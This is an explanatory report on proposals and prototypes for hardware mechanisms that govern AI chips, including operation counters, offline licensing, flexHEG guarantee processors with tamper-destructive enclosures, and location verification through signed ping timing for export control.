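The paper does not record who wrote which part, but its citations give some indication. Immler had co-designed a tamper-resistant envelope that needs no battery, and the paper describes that approach in detail. Bhasin and Picek had helped show that an attacker can work out the structure of a neural network from a chip's electromagnetic emissions, and the paper cites that study in its warning that machine learning is making side-channel attacks stronger.

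The paper covers four mechanisms: verifiable training and inference, verifiable cluster configuration, location verification and offline licensing. All four draw on earlier policy work. For each mechanism, the paper describes how it might work, how someone might attack it and what remains unknown. It lists 24 open questions in all and reports no original experiments.

*Verifiable training and inference* covers three kinds of claim: how much computation took place, what type of work it was, and details such as whether a training set included dangerous material. Such details are especially hard to verify in a large cluster, because developers often split a model into stages on different chips, and only some of those chips handle the input data. Even a trustworthy signed report from one chip may therefore contain little about the whole training run.

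*Verifiable cluster configuration* develops RAND's second mechanism, the fixed set, which resembles the Commerce Department's example of 256 chips with only a slow connection to anything outside the group. O'Gara and colleagues object that chips in large clusters break down often enough that operators need to replace them, which is difficult if the group is permanently fixed.

Their alternative is an adjustable cap on how many other chips each chip can exchange data with. Each chip has a cryptographic identity and exchanges data only with chips it has recognised, and a regulator can change the cap. One way to enforce the cap is to encrypt everything a chip sends to other chips and limit who receives the decryption keys. The H100 already has circuits that encrypt traffic to its host computer, but its faster direct links to other chips would probably need them too. Future chips may get these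 circuits anyway, because customers want to protect their models from theft.

An owner could still get around either version by compromising a few devices. In one common training method, separate groups of chips process different data and then average their *gradients*, the corrections to the model. A few compromised devices could pass those averages between groups that are supposed to be separate. To cheat a licensing scheme, an owner has to unlock every chip in the cluster. Training methods that need little communication also weaken cluster limits more than they weaken licensing.

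### What the engineers added

The August paper gives much more weight to the threat to individual parts than the January reports do. It takes its three classes of adversary from CNAS and its list of meters from RAND. It assesses whether eight kinds of component that a mechanism might need would hold up against the chip's owner. Most of these components already exist in some form, but engineers designed them to resist other attackers.

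| Component | Purpose in a mechanism | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic module | Stores keys and signs reports | It will correctly sign false data |
| Trusted execution environment | Checks a model without revealing it | Encryption can slow AI work |
| Monotonic counter | Keeps a total that can only rise | The total has to survive a power cut |
| Secure meter | Counts operations or data transfers | Users can reset today's performance counters |
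| Secure memory | Keeps keys and licences without power | It needs frequent rewriting and strict protection |
| Real-time clock | Makes licences expire on a date | An owner may slow it through its temperature or power supply |
| Tamper protection | Detects interference and responds | It has to cover side channels as well as break-ins |
| Offline power source | Keeps sensors running in transit and storage | An owner may remove or drain the battery |

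Adding a component such as a real-time clock can change the policy options. To stop owners from saving up licences, Petrie proposed making them prove that they had used their old ones before they got more. With a trustworthy clock, a regulator could simply put an expiry date on each licence.

The paper also lists specific ways a chip could disable itself after an attack. It could delete the key it needs to start, burn fuses, or erase the calibration values for its connections. More destructive options include high voltage, acid, a material that expands with heat and shatters the chip, and a thin layer of *nanothermite*, a reactive powder that would burn the circuits. With several of these methods, a false alarm would ruin an expensive processor.

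Protection also has to work while the chip is switched off, for instance during shipping. A battery inside the enclosure could power the sensors. If someone removed a larger battery outside it, the system could allow enough time for ordinary maintenance and then use the inner battery to trigger a response. The envelope that Immler helped to design uses a *physical unclonable function* (PUF) instead of a battery. A PUF turns tiny manufacturing differences into a cryptographic key. The device derives the key by measuring its enclosure. Damage changes the measurements, so the device can no longer derive the key or read the data encrypted with it.

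The paper proposes testing existing protections on high-performance chips, but this may be hard without help from the chips' designers. It suggests starting with field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits a user can reconfigure. Interviews from 2024, reported in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), support this concern. Hardware security academics said that hardware companies rarely ask leading research laboratories to stress-test their products. One expert said that researchers had broken every hardware security module (a hardened device for storing keys) they had obtained. This is one person's account, but it is a reason not to assume that components already on sale are good enough.

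In a December policy primer, CNAS (2024) recommended funding research through bodies such as DARPA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It also proposed that the Commerce Department define a set of security and governance features and exempt chips with those features from new export restrictions. Officials would need answers to many of the engineers' 24 questions to write a sound list of features.

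### Keeping count through a power cut

The monotonic counter is an example of the engineers' contribution. A licensing scheme needs a total that never goes down, or an owner could turn it back and reuse an allowance. A chip's fast working memory can keep up with a rapidly rising total but loses it when the power goes off. Flash memory keeps its contents without power, but it is slow to write to and wears out with frequent use. A count of clock cycles may rise a billion times a second, so the chip cannot save every change to flash.

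O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the total at regular intervals, such as once an hour, which would mean about 43,800 writes over five years of continuous use. But with hourly saves alone, an owner who cut the power after 59 minutes every time would never have any use recorded.

A *capacitor*, a part that stores a small electric charge, can close the loophole. When the power supply fails, the charge keeps the circuit running just long enough to copy the latest total to flash. The owner might then tamper with the capacitor, so it also needs protection.

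The paper also describes a counter without a capacitor that rounds up by a set amount at each start. If that amount is at least as much work as the chip could have done since its last save, the owner gains nothing by cutting the power. But honest owners lose part of their allowance whenever a machine crashes. How much they should lose and whether they can claim it back are questions for both the regulator and the circuit designer.

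Fuses suit a slower count, such as the number of licences a chip has activated. The chip burns one fuse for each licence, and nobody can restore a burned fuse, so the total cannot fall. This works only for numbers that stay fairly small, so something else has to count the work done under each licence.

### Petrie's off-switch

Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) avoids storing the count. Petrie also co-wrote the August workshop's paper but does not cite it here, so the workshop's influence is uncertain. The main idea is closer to the fallback in Petrie's firmware paper, which uses a request containing a random number. Petrie now builds that method into thousands of small circuits, called *security blocks*, spread across the chip.

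Each block generates a *nonce*, a random number used once, and the chip passes it to the authoriser, probably through the owner. The authoriser signs a licence valid only for that nonce. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance, which then falls by one with each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops the function it controls. That function might be as simple as directing data left or right according to the first digit of its address. But if even one part of the chip misdirects data, the whole computation can go wrong.

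When the power goes off, the allowance returns to zero. When it comes back, the block generates a new nonce, and old licences do not match it. An owner therefore gains nothing by cutting the power, and the block needs neither flash memory nor a capacitor. Each nonce has 128 bits, so repeats are extremely unlikely. A million chips with 10,000 blocks each, using two licences per block a day for five years, would need about 36 trillion licences. The chance that a new nonce matches any earlier one would still be around 10^-25. (Petrie's own working says 1,000 blocks per chip, which would make both figures ten times smaller.)

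The drawback is that the chips need fresh licences after every restart. Petrie suggests making licences last for days, so that a broken network connection does not immediately stop the chips, and using satellite links or couriers as a backup. Longer licences do not help if a data centre loses power and its connection at the same time.

The blocks take up little space. Checking the signature takes about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and Petrie estimates that a whole block needs fewer than 40,000. Ten thousand blocks would then need fewer than 400 million transistors, less than 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. This largely answers Rohlf's objection about lost area, although thousands of extra circuits could still complicate the chip's layout.

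The large number of blocks is meant to make attacks expensive. An attacker can sometimes make a circuit skip a check by disturbing it with a laser or a sudden change in voltage, but here that would have to work on thousands of separate circuits. Someone with a *focused ion beam*, a tool that can edit finished chips, would need to make thousands of precise changes to each one. Petrie proposes placing the security transistors right beside the ones they control, so that an edit could easily ruin the chip. The design is intended to stop a secret project with a billion dollars from unlocking more than 10,000 chips. Resisting a state that attacks openly is a more ambitious goal.

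Putting many blocks on a chip does not help if they all share a flaw. An attacker who found a mistake in the signature check could use it on 10,000 blocks as easily as on one. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several block designs on each chip.

One variant brings back the fuse counter to make each nonce unique, in case the random number generator is faulty. The nonce combines a fixed block number with a count of past licences. The count is stored in *antifuses*, links that a chip can permanently connect instead of breaking. Daily licences for five years would need about 2,000 of them. But writing to an antifuse requires a high voltage from outside the block, and an attacker may be able to disable that supply. If the count then stopped increasing, the same nonce would repeat and the old licence could be reused.

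Another variant uses no cryptography. The block and the authoriser share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence must reveal 50 of them, chosen at random by the block. After about 100 licences, an attacker who had recorded them all might know half the secret and need around 2^25 guesses to forge the next licence. At one guess a second, this would take about a year.

The design leaves some old problems unsolved and adds new ones. Petrie hardwires the authoriser's public key into the circuit, whereas the firmware version kept it in software that the manufacturer could replace. This removes one line of attack, but it also fixes which private keys can approve the chip's use for as long as the chip lasts. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to sign and giving different batches of chips different keys. The paper does not cover how the authoriser decides whom to license.

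Data centres that are cut off from the internet for security may object to sending out nonces. Petrie estimates the data at about 10 kilobytes, but 10,000 nonces of 128 bits come to 160 kilobytes for each chip. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, each licence renewal would send out 16 gigabytes of random-looking numbers, and an inspector could not easily tell whether they concealed stolen data. The paper does not report that anyone has built or simulated the circuit, and a real one would need years of work and the support of a leading chip designer.

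### Uptake among engineers

In July 2025, O'Gara and colleagues presented the August workshop's paper in a ten-minute spotlight talk at a workshop on technical AI governance during the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The audience had chosen to attend a governance event, so the talk is weak evidence of interest among chip engineers.

A seminar in Japan came closer to the hardware security profession. Bhasin, Picek and Kota Yoshida of the Japanese research institute AIST organised NII Shonan Meeting 253 for 14–17 September 2026. Its programme, *Cutting-edge AI and Hardware Security*, mentions HEMs in one sentence, which repeats the abstract of the 2025 paper almost word for word. None of the programme's 13 topics concerns governance. Most are about using AI to attack or design hardware, though a few, such as weaknesses in AI chips and hardware roots of trust, would matter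 to anyone building a HEM.

The organisers planned to ask participants beforehand what they wanted to discuss, which gave those interested in HEMs a chance to raise them. According to the programme, attackers can now use AI to model some PUFs and predict their keys. Designers who want to rely on PUF enclosures will need to find out whether the same attack works on those enclosures.

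## What came of the plan to add a rule-checking processor to AI chips?

The plan for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs) has produced a detailed design and tests of a few parts, but nobody seems to have published a test of a complete device. The licensing schemes of 2024 only control how long a chip may run, whereas a flexHEG would check the chip's work against rules that can change after the sale. It could also disable the chip if the owner tried to remove the checks.

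### From a memo to a three-part report

David Dalrymple of ARIA, the British research funding agency, came up with the original concept. A short memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (August 2024), explains the reasoning. Governments usually punish rule-breakers afterwards, which is little help if the breach has already caused a catastrophe. The memo therefore proposes chips that would block forbidden computations.

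They required that nobody be able to bypass the check, even by sophisticated physical tampering, without permanently disabling the chip, and that decision-makers be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. They rated the necessary parts at technology readiness levels (TRLs) between 2 and 6 and wanted to bring all of them to at least 7. They believed that with a concentrated effort they could show "compelling prototypes" by the end of 2025.

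A longer interim report, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, followed on 23 August 2024. James Petrie, who had designed the firmware licensing scheme, wrote it with Onni Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and with Nora Ammann and Dalrymple of ARIA. They proposed the device as a substitute for the trusted third party that rival states lack. They were confident that some version would work but unsure how secure it could be.

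ARIA then commissioned a three-part study, which appeared in April 2025. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives an overview, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers the engineering, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) covers uses between states. In the overview, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues thank Gabriel Kulp and TamperSec's founder, Jonathan Happel, among others, for discussions and comments, so people who build hardware had at least some influence on the design.

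### The guarantee processor and the interlock

The *guarantee processor* is a small general-purpose computer beside or inside the AI chip. It holds the rules as software, checks the chip's work against them and signs a statement of the result. Because the checking happens on the device, the statement can be very short. A developer could prove that a model took fewer than a certain number of operations without revealing the exact number, the code or the data.

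Petrie and Aarne want the processor to be able to repeat a sample of the AI chip's calculations. To do this, it should ideally have as much computing power as one of the 192 computing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip, or about half a percent of the chip's total. A processor this small could be open source without revealing the AI chip's trade secrets. Inspectors could compare the published design with scans of randomly chosen devices. Distrustful states could also put three processors from different manufacturers in each device and go by the majority, though a single compromised processor might then be able to sabotage the chip.

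A processor that only monitors the AI chip from outside its data path is easier to fool, because an attacker can alter the readings before they reach it. The *interlock* sits on the only path by which data and instructions enter the AI chip. It can inspect and block them, and it can encrypt the chip's output so that only approved chips can read it. Engineers could then treat the AI chip as a black box, which would help if its manufacturer refused to share the design or the other side did not trust it.

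The closer the interlock is to the chip's computing cores, the more data it has to handle. Petrie and Aarne estimate what encryption would cost at three places on an H100:

| Position of the interlock | Data per second | Cost, as a share of the chip's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Between the chip and its memory | 3,000 gigabytes | About 11% |
| On the fast links to nearby chips | 900 gigabytes | About 3% |
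| On the route to the wider network | 128 gigabytes | About 0.5% |

They favour the cheapest position, the *network interface controller* (NIC), which connects each AI server to the rest of the cluster. Modern NICs already contain programmable processors and encryption circuits, and a data centre can replace one maker's NIC with another's. Amazon already uses its own NICs as a security boundary between customers.

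However, a NIC handles only traffic that leaves the server for the wider network. In Nvidia's NVL72 racks, 72 chips exchange data over separate, faster links, so a NIC would miss much of what they do together. The NIC could also read the chips' memory directly, but a sophisticated owner might be able to falsify those readings because they pass through several other components on the way.

To link many devices, the operator first declares which chips will communicate. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of its permitted partners, generates a session key and sends it to them encrypted. From then on, only those partners can read its data. The processor can look up the public keys in a list stored on the device or get them from an outside authority, which would then see every cluster before it started work and could refuse permission. The two designs use almost the same electronics,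 but the second gives a regulator far more power.

For efficiency, each device uses the same session key for all its partners. An attacker who broke into one device could therefore read the data its partners send, and might be able to forge it.

### Enclosures for hot chips

An owner who could reach the guarantee processor could disconnect it, so the flexHEG design seals it in an enclosure with the AI chip and its memory. A conductive mesh in the walls changes its electrical properties when cut, and other sensors watch for lasers, radiation, and sudden changes in voltage or temperature. If they detect an attack, the device erases its secret keys. It can also destroy the AI chip, for example by releasing a high voltage from charged capacitors, which engineers could add to existing hardware.

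Tamper evidence may be enough if the device only has to prove what a chip has done. A device that enforces rules also needs a destructive response to tampering, so that it disables the chip before an attacker can bypass the rules.

The enclosure also has to let out heat, up to 1,200 watts for Nvidia's B200 chip. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues calculated that a copper wall two centimetres thick, placed directly on a 700-watt chip, would leave the chip 42 °C hotter than the outside of the wall. A chip can tolerate that if the outside stays cool, but the calculation was for plain copper with no sensors in it. Two other ideas are a sealed liquid loop that passes its heat through the wall, and walls made of metal foam. Air could flow through the foam, but an attacker could not push a straight tool through it, and a radio sensor inside would detect changes in its shape.

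Maintenance may be a harder problem than heat. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, the run stopped 466 times in 54 days. Confirmed hardware faults caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. Technicians have to reach broken parts, but each time they open the hardware, an attacker has a chance to tamper with it and can more easily disguise the tampering as a repair.

An enclosure around a whole rack would be quicker to design than one for each chip, because it could follow standard rack dimensions. But one break-in would expose many chips, and one failure could force the operator to open the whole enclosure. To avoid that, operators could put spare chips inside and leave the broken ones in place. This would be easier in Nvidia's racks, where central switches connect the chips, than in Google's grids, where a broken chip disrupts the routes between others.

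To keep the sensors running in transit, the memo suggests batteries or a power supply during shipment, as in refrigerated transport. It also describes a fail-safe circuit that needs electricity to hold back the destructive mechanism, so cutting the power would trigger the mechanism rather than disable it. This would also ruin an honest owner's chip if its battery ran flat.

Existing products give some idea of what is possible. Petrie and Aarne found four devices, from IBM and a company called Private Machines, with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US government standard for cryptographic devices. Nobody has publicly broken them, although researchers did break an older IBM device. In August 2024 the authors thought it unclear whether a state could defeat the best enclosures. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne thought that states probably could, at an unknown cost per device. This is a serious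 problem for the plan, because its first requirement was that nobody could get round the check. Petrie and Aarne argue that a flexHEG only needs to make cheating cost more than it is worth, with help from inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

A treaty adds another difficulty because the states under inspection may help design the device. A state could favour an enclosure with a hidden weakness to a particular kind of laser, or secretly add a flaw that would later let it sabotage other countries' chips.

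### Counting operations across a cluster

Petrie and Aarne work out one rule in detail, a limit on the number of operations that go into a model. In their scheme, every interlock keeps a log with a separate entry for each chip that could have influenced its data.

1. The operator switches each chip off and on again to clear its memory.
2. Its interlock creates a new session number and starts a count at zero. The count rises as the chip works.
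3. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the interlock attaches its whole log.
4. The receiving interlock adds any new entries to its own log. If a chip is already listed, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

The sum of a log's entries is the number of operations that could have contributed to the data on that chip. A single running total could count the same operations twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back with a total of 3,000. If chip A added that total to its own 2,000, it would record 5,000 operations, though only 3,000 had taken place. With a separate entry for each chip, both logs list 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B.

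When data leaves in a continuous stream, the chip might do more work after the interlock has sent the log but before the last of the data has gone. The interlock therefore adds an allowance for this work to the log in advance and stops the stream if the chip exceeds it.

A log for a million chips would take about 30 megabytes. Petrie and Aarne consider this small compared with the gigabytes that chips usually exchange. The log would still be larger than a small message, so the scheme suits large transfers better than frequent small ones. They suggest that some devices could summarise the counts for groups of chips.

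The obvious way to cheat is to disguise the results of one run as training data for another. The interlock could require an auditor to confirm that the data came from people. It could also accept only data that an auditor had seen some time earlier, which the auditor could prove with a *hash*, a short digital fingerprint. If each run may use 10^26 operations and outside data must be three months old, a developer who wanted to reach 10^27 would need ten successive runs with nine waits between them, which would take at least 27 months. Petrie and Aarne count ten waits and give 30 months. They think even a few seconds' delay might be enough against separate runs that secretly exchange results at the same time.

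The scheme depends on an accurate count from each chip, which Petrie and Aarne assume the interlock has. The count might come from the chip's performance counters, its instructions or its power use, but an owner can manipulate the existing counters, and power use gives only an approximate figure. The design is therefore more convincing about how to add up counts from many chips than about how to get an accurate count from each.

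Other rules need much more information. To check whether a developer used a particular training method, the guarantee processors would need a *compute graph*, a record of every operation and the data it used. Petrie and Aarne estimate that each chip would produce about 10 kilobytes of this record per second, or about a gigabyte per second for 100,000 chips. The devices would therefore have to divide the analysis among themselves. The processors could also recalculate random samples to catch false entries. Petrie and Aarne think that making and checking such records automatically would be the most important breakthrough for the project.

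### Software, firmware, add-on or new chip

A flexHEG does not have to start as a new chip. Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to add its functions:

| Version | What changes | Security | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Programs on the server's main processor keep signed records | Can help prove what ran, but cannot stop the owner from running something else; weak against skilled physical attacks | Shortest; auditors could begin by checking records by hand |
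| Firmware | The manufacturer updates processors already in the hardware | Harder to replace than software, but a well-timed voltage disturbance can defeat some signature checks | Fast to distribute, once manufacturers agree to sign it |
| Retrofitted hardware | The data centre adds a device or replaces one, such as the NIC, and adds an enclosure | Easier to inspect than a proprietary chip, but also easier to disconnect than built-in circuits | Perhaps two to four years if it fits current systems easily |
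| Integrated hardware | The manufacturer builds the processor into the AI chip or its circuit board | Strongest, with the best access to data | 3.7 to 7.9 years |

The last figure combines two estimates. Manufacturers might need one to four years to change all the leading designs, and older chips would then remain useful for the most advanced AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the huge data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. The integrated version could not have met that date, because even if every manufacturer had started in April 2025, it would have displaced older chips around the end of 2028 at the earliest.

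This is why they recommended the NIC, although it is less secure. They roughly estimated that companies might normally accept an extra cost of 1 or 2%, rising to 5% if a regulation required it and perhaps 20% with strong political support.

EQTY Lab and Mithril Security had already started on the software version, using trusted execution environments (TEEs) to create signed records of how a model was trained. Nvidia's system for GPUs, which it calls confidential computing, needs no changes to existing programs. But Gu, Valdez and colleagues, in a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference MLSys, describe it as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. Such a system may be acceptable to a company that already trusts Nvidia, but an open guarantee processor would still suit rival states better.

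### The owner's protections

A device that can stop a chip could also become a tool for spying or political pressure. In a talk in February 2025, Dalrymple (2025), in *flexHEG*, divided the device's duties between the owner and the authority that sets the rules. The owner should be able to rely on it to keep data secret and unaltered. The authority should be able to rely on it to block forbidden computations, whatever the owner tries. Dalrymple listed these protections for owners:

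- The device must never become a channel for covert surveillance, whatever later updates contain.
- Its basic functions must work without an internet connection, or with a one-way link that lets data in but not out. Even a location check could use signals from satellites, so the chip would not have to send anything.
- The authority may restrict the chip only under policies it has disclosed, with no secret way to shut it down.

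The owner's protection also depends on who can change the rules. A flexHEG update would need signatures from a set number of parties, such as five out of seven governments, instead of the manufacturer's signature alone. A small adjustment within an agreed range could need fewer signatures than a new set of rules. The parties could also vote to change who belongs to the group, so a system run by one country could later come under international control.

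To force owners to install updates, the device could require a regularly renewed licence that names the oldest rules still allowed. The reports suggest updating about every three months. Dalrymple wanted updates to be possible about every ten minutes, in case of an AI emergency. Shorter intervals let rules change faster but give owners less time to deal with a missing licence or a faulty update.

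Dalrymple also wanted the parties to be able to rule out certain future policies permanently, so that owners would not have to rely on later governments' restraint. Two months later, the overview that Dalrymple co-wrote described this as probably infeasible for early versions. Petrie and colleagues explain that the designers would need a formal language for defining "surveillance" or "back door" exactly. They would also need a bottom layer of firmware that nobody could change, so it would have to be correct from the start.

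A simpler safeguard would always let owners return to a basic set of rules, such as a limit on cluster size, if they rejected an update. Governments could then never force them to accept stricter rules. But this safeguard has a similar weakness, because if someone found a security flaw in the basic rules, nobody could repair it without the owners' cooperation.

The overview also gave up other parts of the original vision. The memo had promised checks so private that nobody would need registers of chips or human inspections. Petrie and colleagues concluded that a chip cannot detect every kind of misuse. For example, searching a program for security flaws looks like the same computation whether the aim is to repair them or exploit them. They also thought it implausible that anyone could justify complete trust in a new device before it was widely used. Early flexHEGs would therefore need occasional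 inspections, and inspectors would need a list of who owned the chips and where they were.

They thought the best way to preserve the spirit of Dalrymple's protections was a device that only verifies, with no forced updates. The rest would depend on ordinary diplomacy, because a state could still break the rules and accept the consequences. They cite a simple game-theory model of when an agreement would hold. In their example, a party that cheats is caught early enough that its chance of winning an AI race is at most 75%. The agreement is stable if the parties see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe without it and value victory less than about 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power.

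In a rough calculation that values both defeat and catastrophe at zero, a government that cheats can expect a payoff of 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, compared with 1 for keeping the agreement. The agreement's stability is therefore quite sensitive to how much a government thinks it would gain by winning, and no chip can measure that.

### What people have built

When the interim report came out in August 2024, a team was already building a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts. Each unit would cost less than $5,000, most of it for the AI processor, and all the hardware and software would be open source. Petrie and colleagues meant the proof of concept as a starting point for other researchers and did not expect it to meet the full security requirements.

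In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne mentioned a flexHEG prototype that measures a chip's power use at high resolution. They did not say whether this is the same device or give any test results. Power readings are hard to fake without altering the hardware, but a device that only measures power has no interlock, so it cannot inspect the data or block a computation.

The best-documented experiment concerns the self-destruct mechanism. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (BSides Las Vegas, 2025) describes a security conference talk on 5 August 2025 that proposed fitting a commercial detonator, of a type used in the oil industry, to a GPU's heat sink. If a sensor detected tampering, the explosion would shatter the chip before an attacker could extract its keys. The detonator would cost about $9 and avoid the special manufacturing that nanothermite needs.

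The speaker worked with a licensed explosives team to test eight arrangements of explosives on Nvidia's P100, an older data centre GPU. Of the six that used only a detonator, two pulverised the chip, one knocked it loose, and three left it intact or had no clear effect. The remaining two used other explosives and destroyed the chip. The text calls the method reliable, but the results show only that a well-placed detonator can destroy a GPU. They depended heavily on where the detonator was, and only one outcome is reported for each arrangement.

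The text also calls the method suitable for immediate use but leaves essential parts for later. The experiment had no tamper sensor to set off the detonator. Nobody had built or certified a container that would make the assembly safe to ship or handle without a licence. The BSides Las Vegas talk gives no false-alarm rate, which would matter a great deal to technicians working beside thousands of small explosives. The speaker thanked the Survival and Flourishing Fund for funding but did not name any of the recipients on the fund's public list.

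Other demonstrations are even less well documented. An undated entry in PL Network, an online directory, describes a team that is designing open, tamper-proof hardware to enforce rules on AI chips. The team says it has held workshops and shown prototypes at the AI Security Forum and elsewhere. The entry does not explain what the prototypes did or whether anyone tried to break them. The company Saturn Data received a separate $500,000 grant in 2024 to work on flexHEG prototypes, according to Longterm Wiki, but it does not seem to have published a result.

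The recipients of the 2024 flexHEG grants had 12 months to build their prototypes. Amodo Design and Earendil do not seem to have published any results from that work. It is unclear whether TamperSec, the University of Southern California, Oregon State University, or Worcester Polytechnic Institute and the University of Massachusetts Amherst completed working parts with their grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists the purpose of most grants only as "general support", so its records do not show which component each recipient was supposed to build.

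As of December 2026, a year after the memo's deadline, the public evidence falls well short of the memo's target. No published test shows a guarantee processor, interlock and enclosure working together on a current AI chip. Some grantees may have made progress in private, particularly on tamper protection, where the fund allowed exceptions to its open-source rule.

A shortage of money and time explains at least part of the gap. Petrie and Aarne thought a full programme would cost between $10 million and $100 million, but the whole 2024 grant round came to $4.1 million. Their estimates for the programme's four main projects add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not including the work of combining the results into one device.

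After the 2025 reports, Ammann and Dalrymple set out a new plan in their essay for IFP, a US think tank. They asked for about $30 million over three years to build a mature prototype at technology readiness level (TRL) 5 or 6, below the memo's target. They also advised against dividing the work among unconnected academic grants, because the results might come slowly and have little relevance to the most advanced chips.

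## How did location checks go from a policy idea to prototypes and a bill in Congress?

Location verification has come closer to widespread use than the other mechanisms in this field. It only has to establish whether an exported chip is still in a country where its owner may keep it, and a server can test that remotely. Policy researchers compared the available methods in 2024, and a prototype existed by the first half of 2025. By early December 2026, Nvidia was monitoring more than 100,000 GPUs with software that can check their location, and congressional leaders had agreed to add a chip-tracking bill to the annual defence act.

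### The need

Because US officials cannot reliably trace chips after export, estimates of the number smuggled to China are rough. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports a CNAS estimate of about 100,000 GPUs in one year, with a range from tens of thousands to a million depending on the assumptions. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, puts the figure for 2024 at 140,000 chips, worth $5–7 billion. In a single case in March 2026, the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of AI chips to China, according to the news report *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*.

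*Location Verification for AI Chips*, by Brass and Aarne (2024) of the think tank IAPS, described how a regulator could use better location information to decide which buyers to investigate and to look for stolen or missing chips. If later chips had governance mechanisms built in, the regulator could also remotely lock any that were in forbidden places. The check therefore had to work even when a chip's owner tried to fake its location.

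That requirement weakens the obvious methods. A chip with a satellite receiver could work out its position, but a nearby transmitter can imitate the satellites' signals. An internet address shows roughly where a connection joins the network, but an owner can route traffic through another country. Longview Philanthropy cites the IAPS paper's finding that such methods may be easy to fool, and concludes that timed replies to signed messages are the most promising alternative.

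### The distance calculation

A trusted server at a known place, called a *landmark*, sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back. The landmark checks the signature and notes how long the exchange took. Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, and the signal has to travel both ways, so:

maximum distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

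A reply after 5 milliseconds puts the chip within 500 km of the landmark, and a reply after 1 millisecond puts it within 100 km. The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delays. Each landmark's limit forms a circle around it, and with several landmarks, the chip has to be where all the circles overlap.

Whether 500 km is precise enough depends on where the landmark is. A circle with that radius around Singapore takes in much of Malaysia and part of Indonesia, but none of mainland China. Around Hanoi, it reaches well into southern China, so a landmark there would need a much faster reply to rule out China.

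An owner can delay a chip's reply, which makes the chip seem farther away. But the owner cannot make the reply arrive before the signal has had time to travel, and cannot prepare it in advance because each test uses a new random number. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so the round trip over fibre between a Singapore landmark and a chip in Shenzhen would take at least 26 milliseconds. The test can therefore prove that a chip is near a landmark but not that it is far away, because a slow reply might come from a smuggled chip or from a congested network.

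The main exception is a stolen key. An owner who extracted the key from the chip could copy it to an ordinary computer beside the landmark, and that computer would respond promptly while the chip ran in another country.

A determined owner could also use a chain of radio or laser links, which are faster than fibre. Light travels about 300 km per millisecond through air, so the links could stretch the 5-millisecond circle from 500 km to almost 750 km. The essay *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* uses this higher speed to set its time limit. Its worked example allows 6 milliseconds, enough for a signal at that speed to travel 900 km each way. The essay assumes that an honest owner's traffic takes 0.03 milliseconds for each kilometre of the round trip, six times the minimum for fibre, so the chip would have to be within 100 km of a landmark to answer in time. It warns that putting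 trusted servers that close to every controlled chip might be prohibitively difficult, though not impossible.

Each millisecond the chip spends signing also adds 100 km to the circle. A verifier could subtract a standard allowance for signing, but an owner who found a way to sign faster could then use the saved time to hide extra distance.

### Longview's specification

The policy need was to know which country a chip was in. In its 2025 call for proposals, Longview turned this into requirements that an engineering team could work to:

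- landmark servers in strategic locations
- a secure protocol between those servers and leading Nvidia GPUs
- accuracy of roughly 100–500 km, which corresponds to replies within 1–5 milliseconds
- strong protection against sophisticated attempts to fake a location
- evidence that the method would work at scale, across many data centres.

Longview chose the accuracy range to suit export controls, which depend on the country, and to keep a chip's exact position private. A more precise system would have cost more and revealed more than the controls required. The results also had an immediate use, because US export rules at the time suggested that data centre operators could show compliance through ping times to nearby secure servers.

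The call also sought a team that would either publish its code for others to build on or run location checks as a service. Satellite links, such as Starlink, were a lower priority. Longview mentioned a possible extension with much greater consequences, in which a chip under offline licensing could lose its licence if it was found to be in a restricted country.

### The prototypes

A first prototype already existed when Longview published its call. Longview said it was in touch with the developers and could introduce applicants to them, but it did not name them. There seems to be no other public record of who they were, so it is unclear whether hardware engineers, governance researchers or both built the prototype.

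Its main weakness was that it trusted the server's central processor (CPU), which runs the machine and passes data to and from the GPU. The landmark relied on the CPU to identify the attached GPU. Because the owner controls the CPU, they could leave the server in Malaysia, send the GPU to China and keep passing the test. Longview suggested either having the GPU sign the replies itself or setting up an encrypted channel through the CPU to the GPU, so that the CPU couldn't alter the data.

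Longview also wanted someone to test whether an attacker could extract the key and how accurate the location estimates remained when an owner deliberately delayed replies. Other tasks were to reduce latency, for example to below 5 milliseconds, and to use the routes of the network's cables to narrow the estimate.

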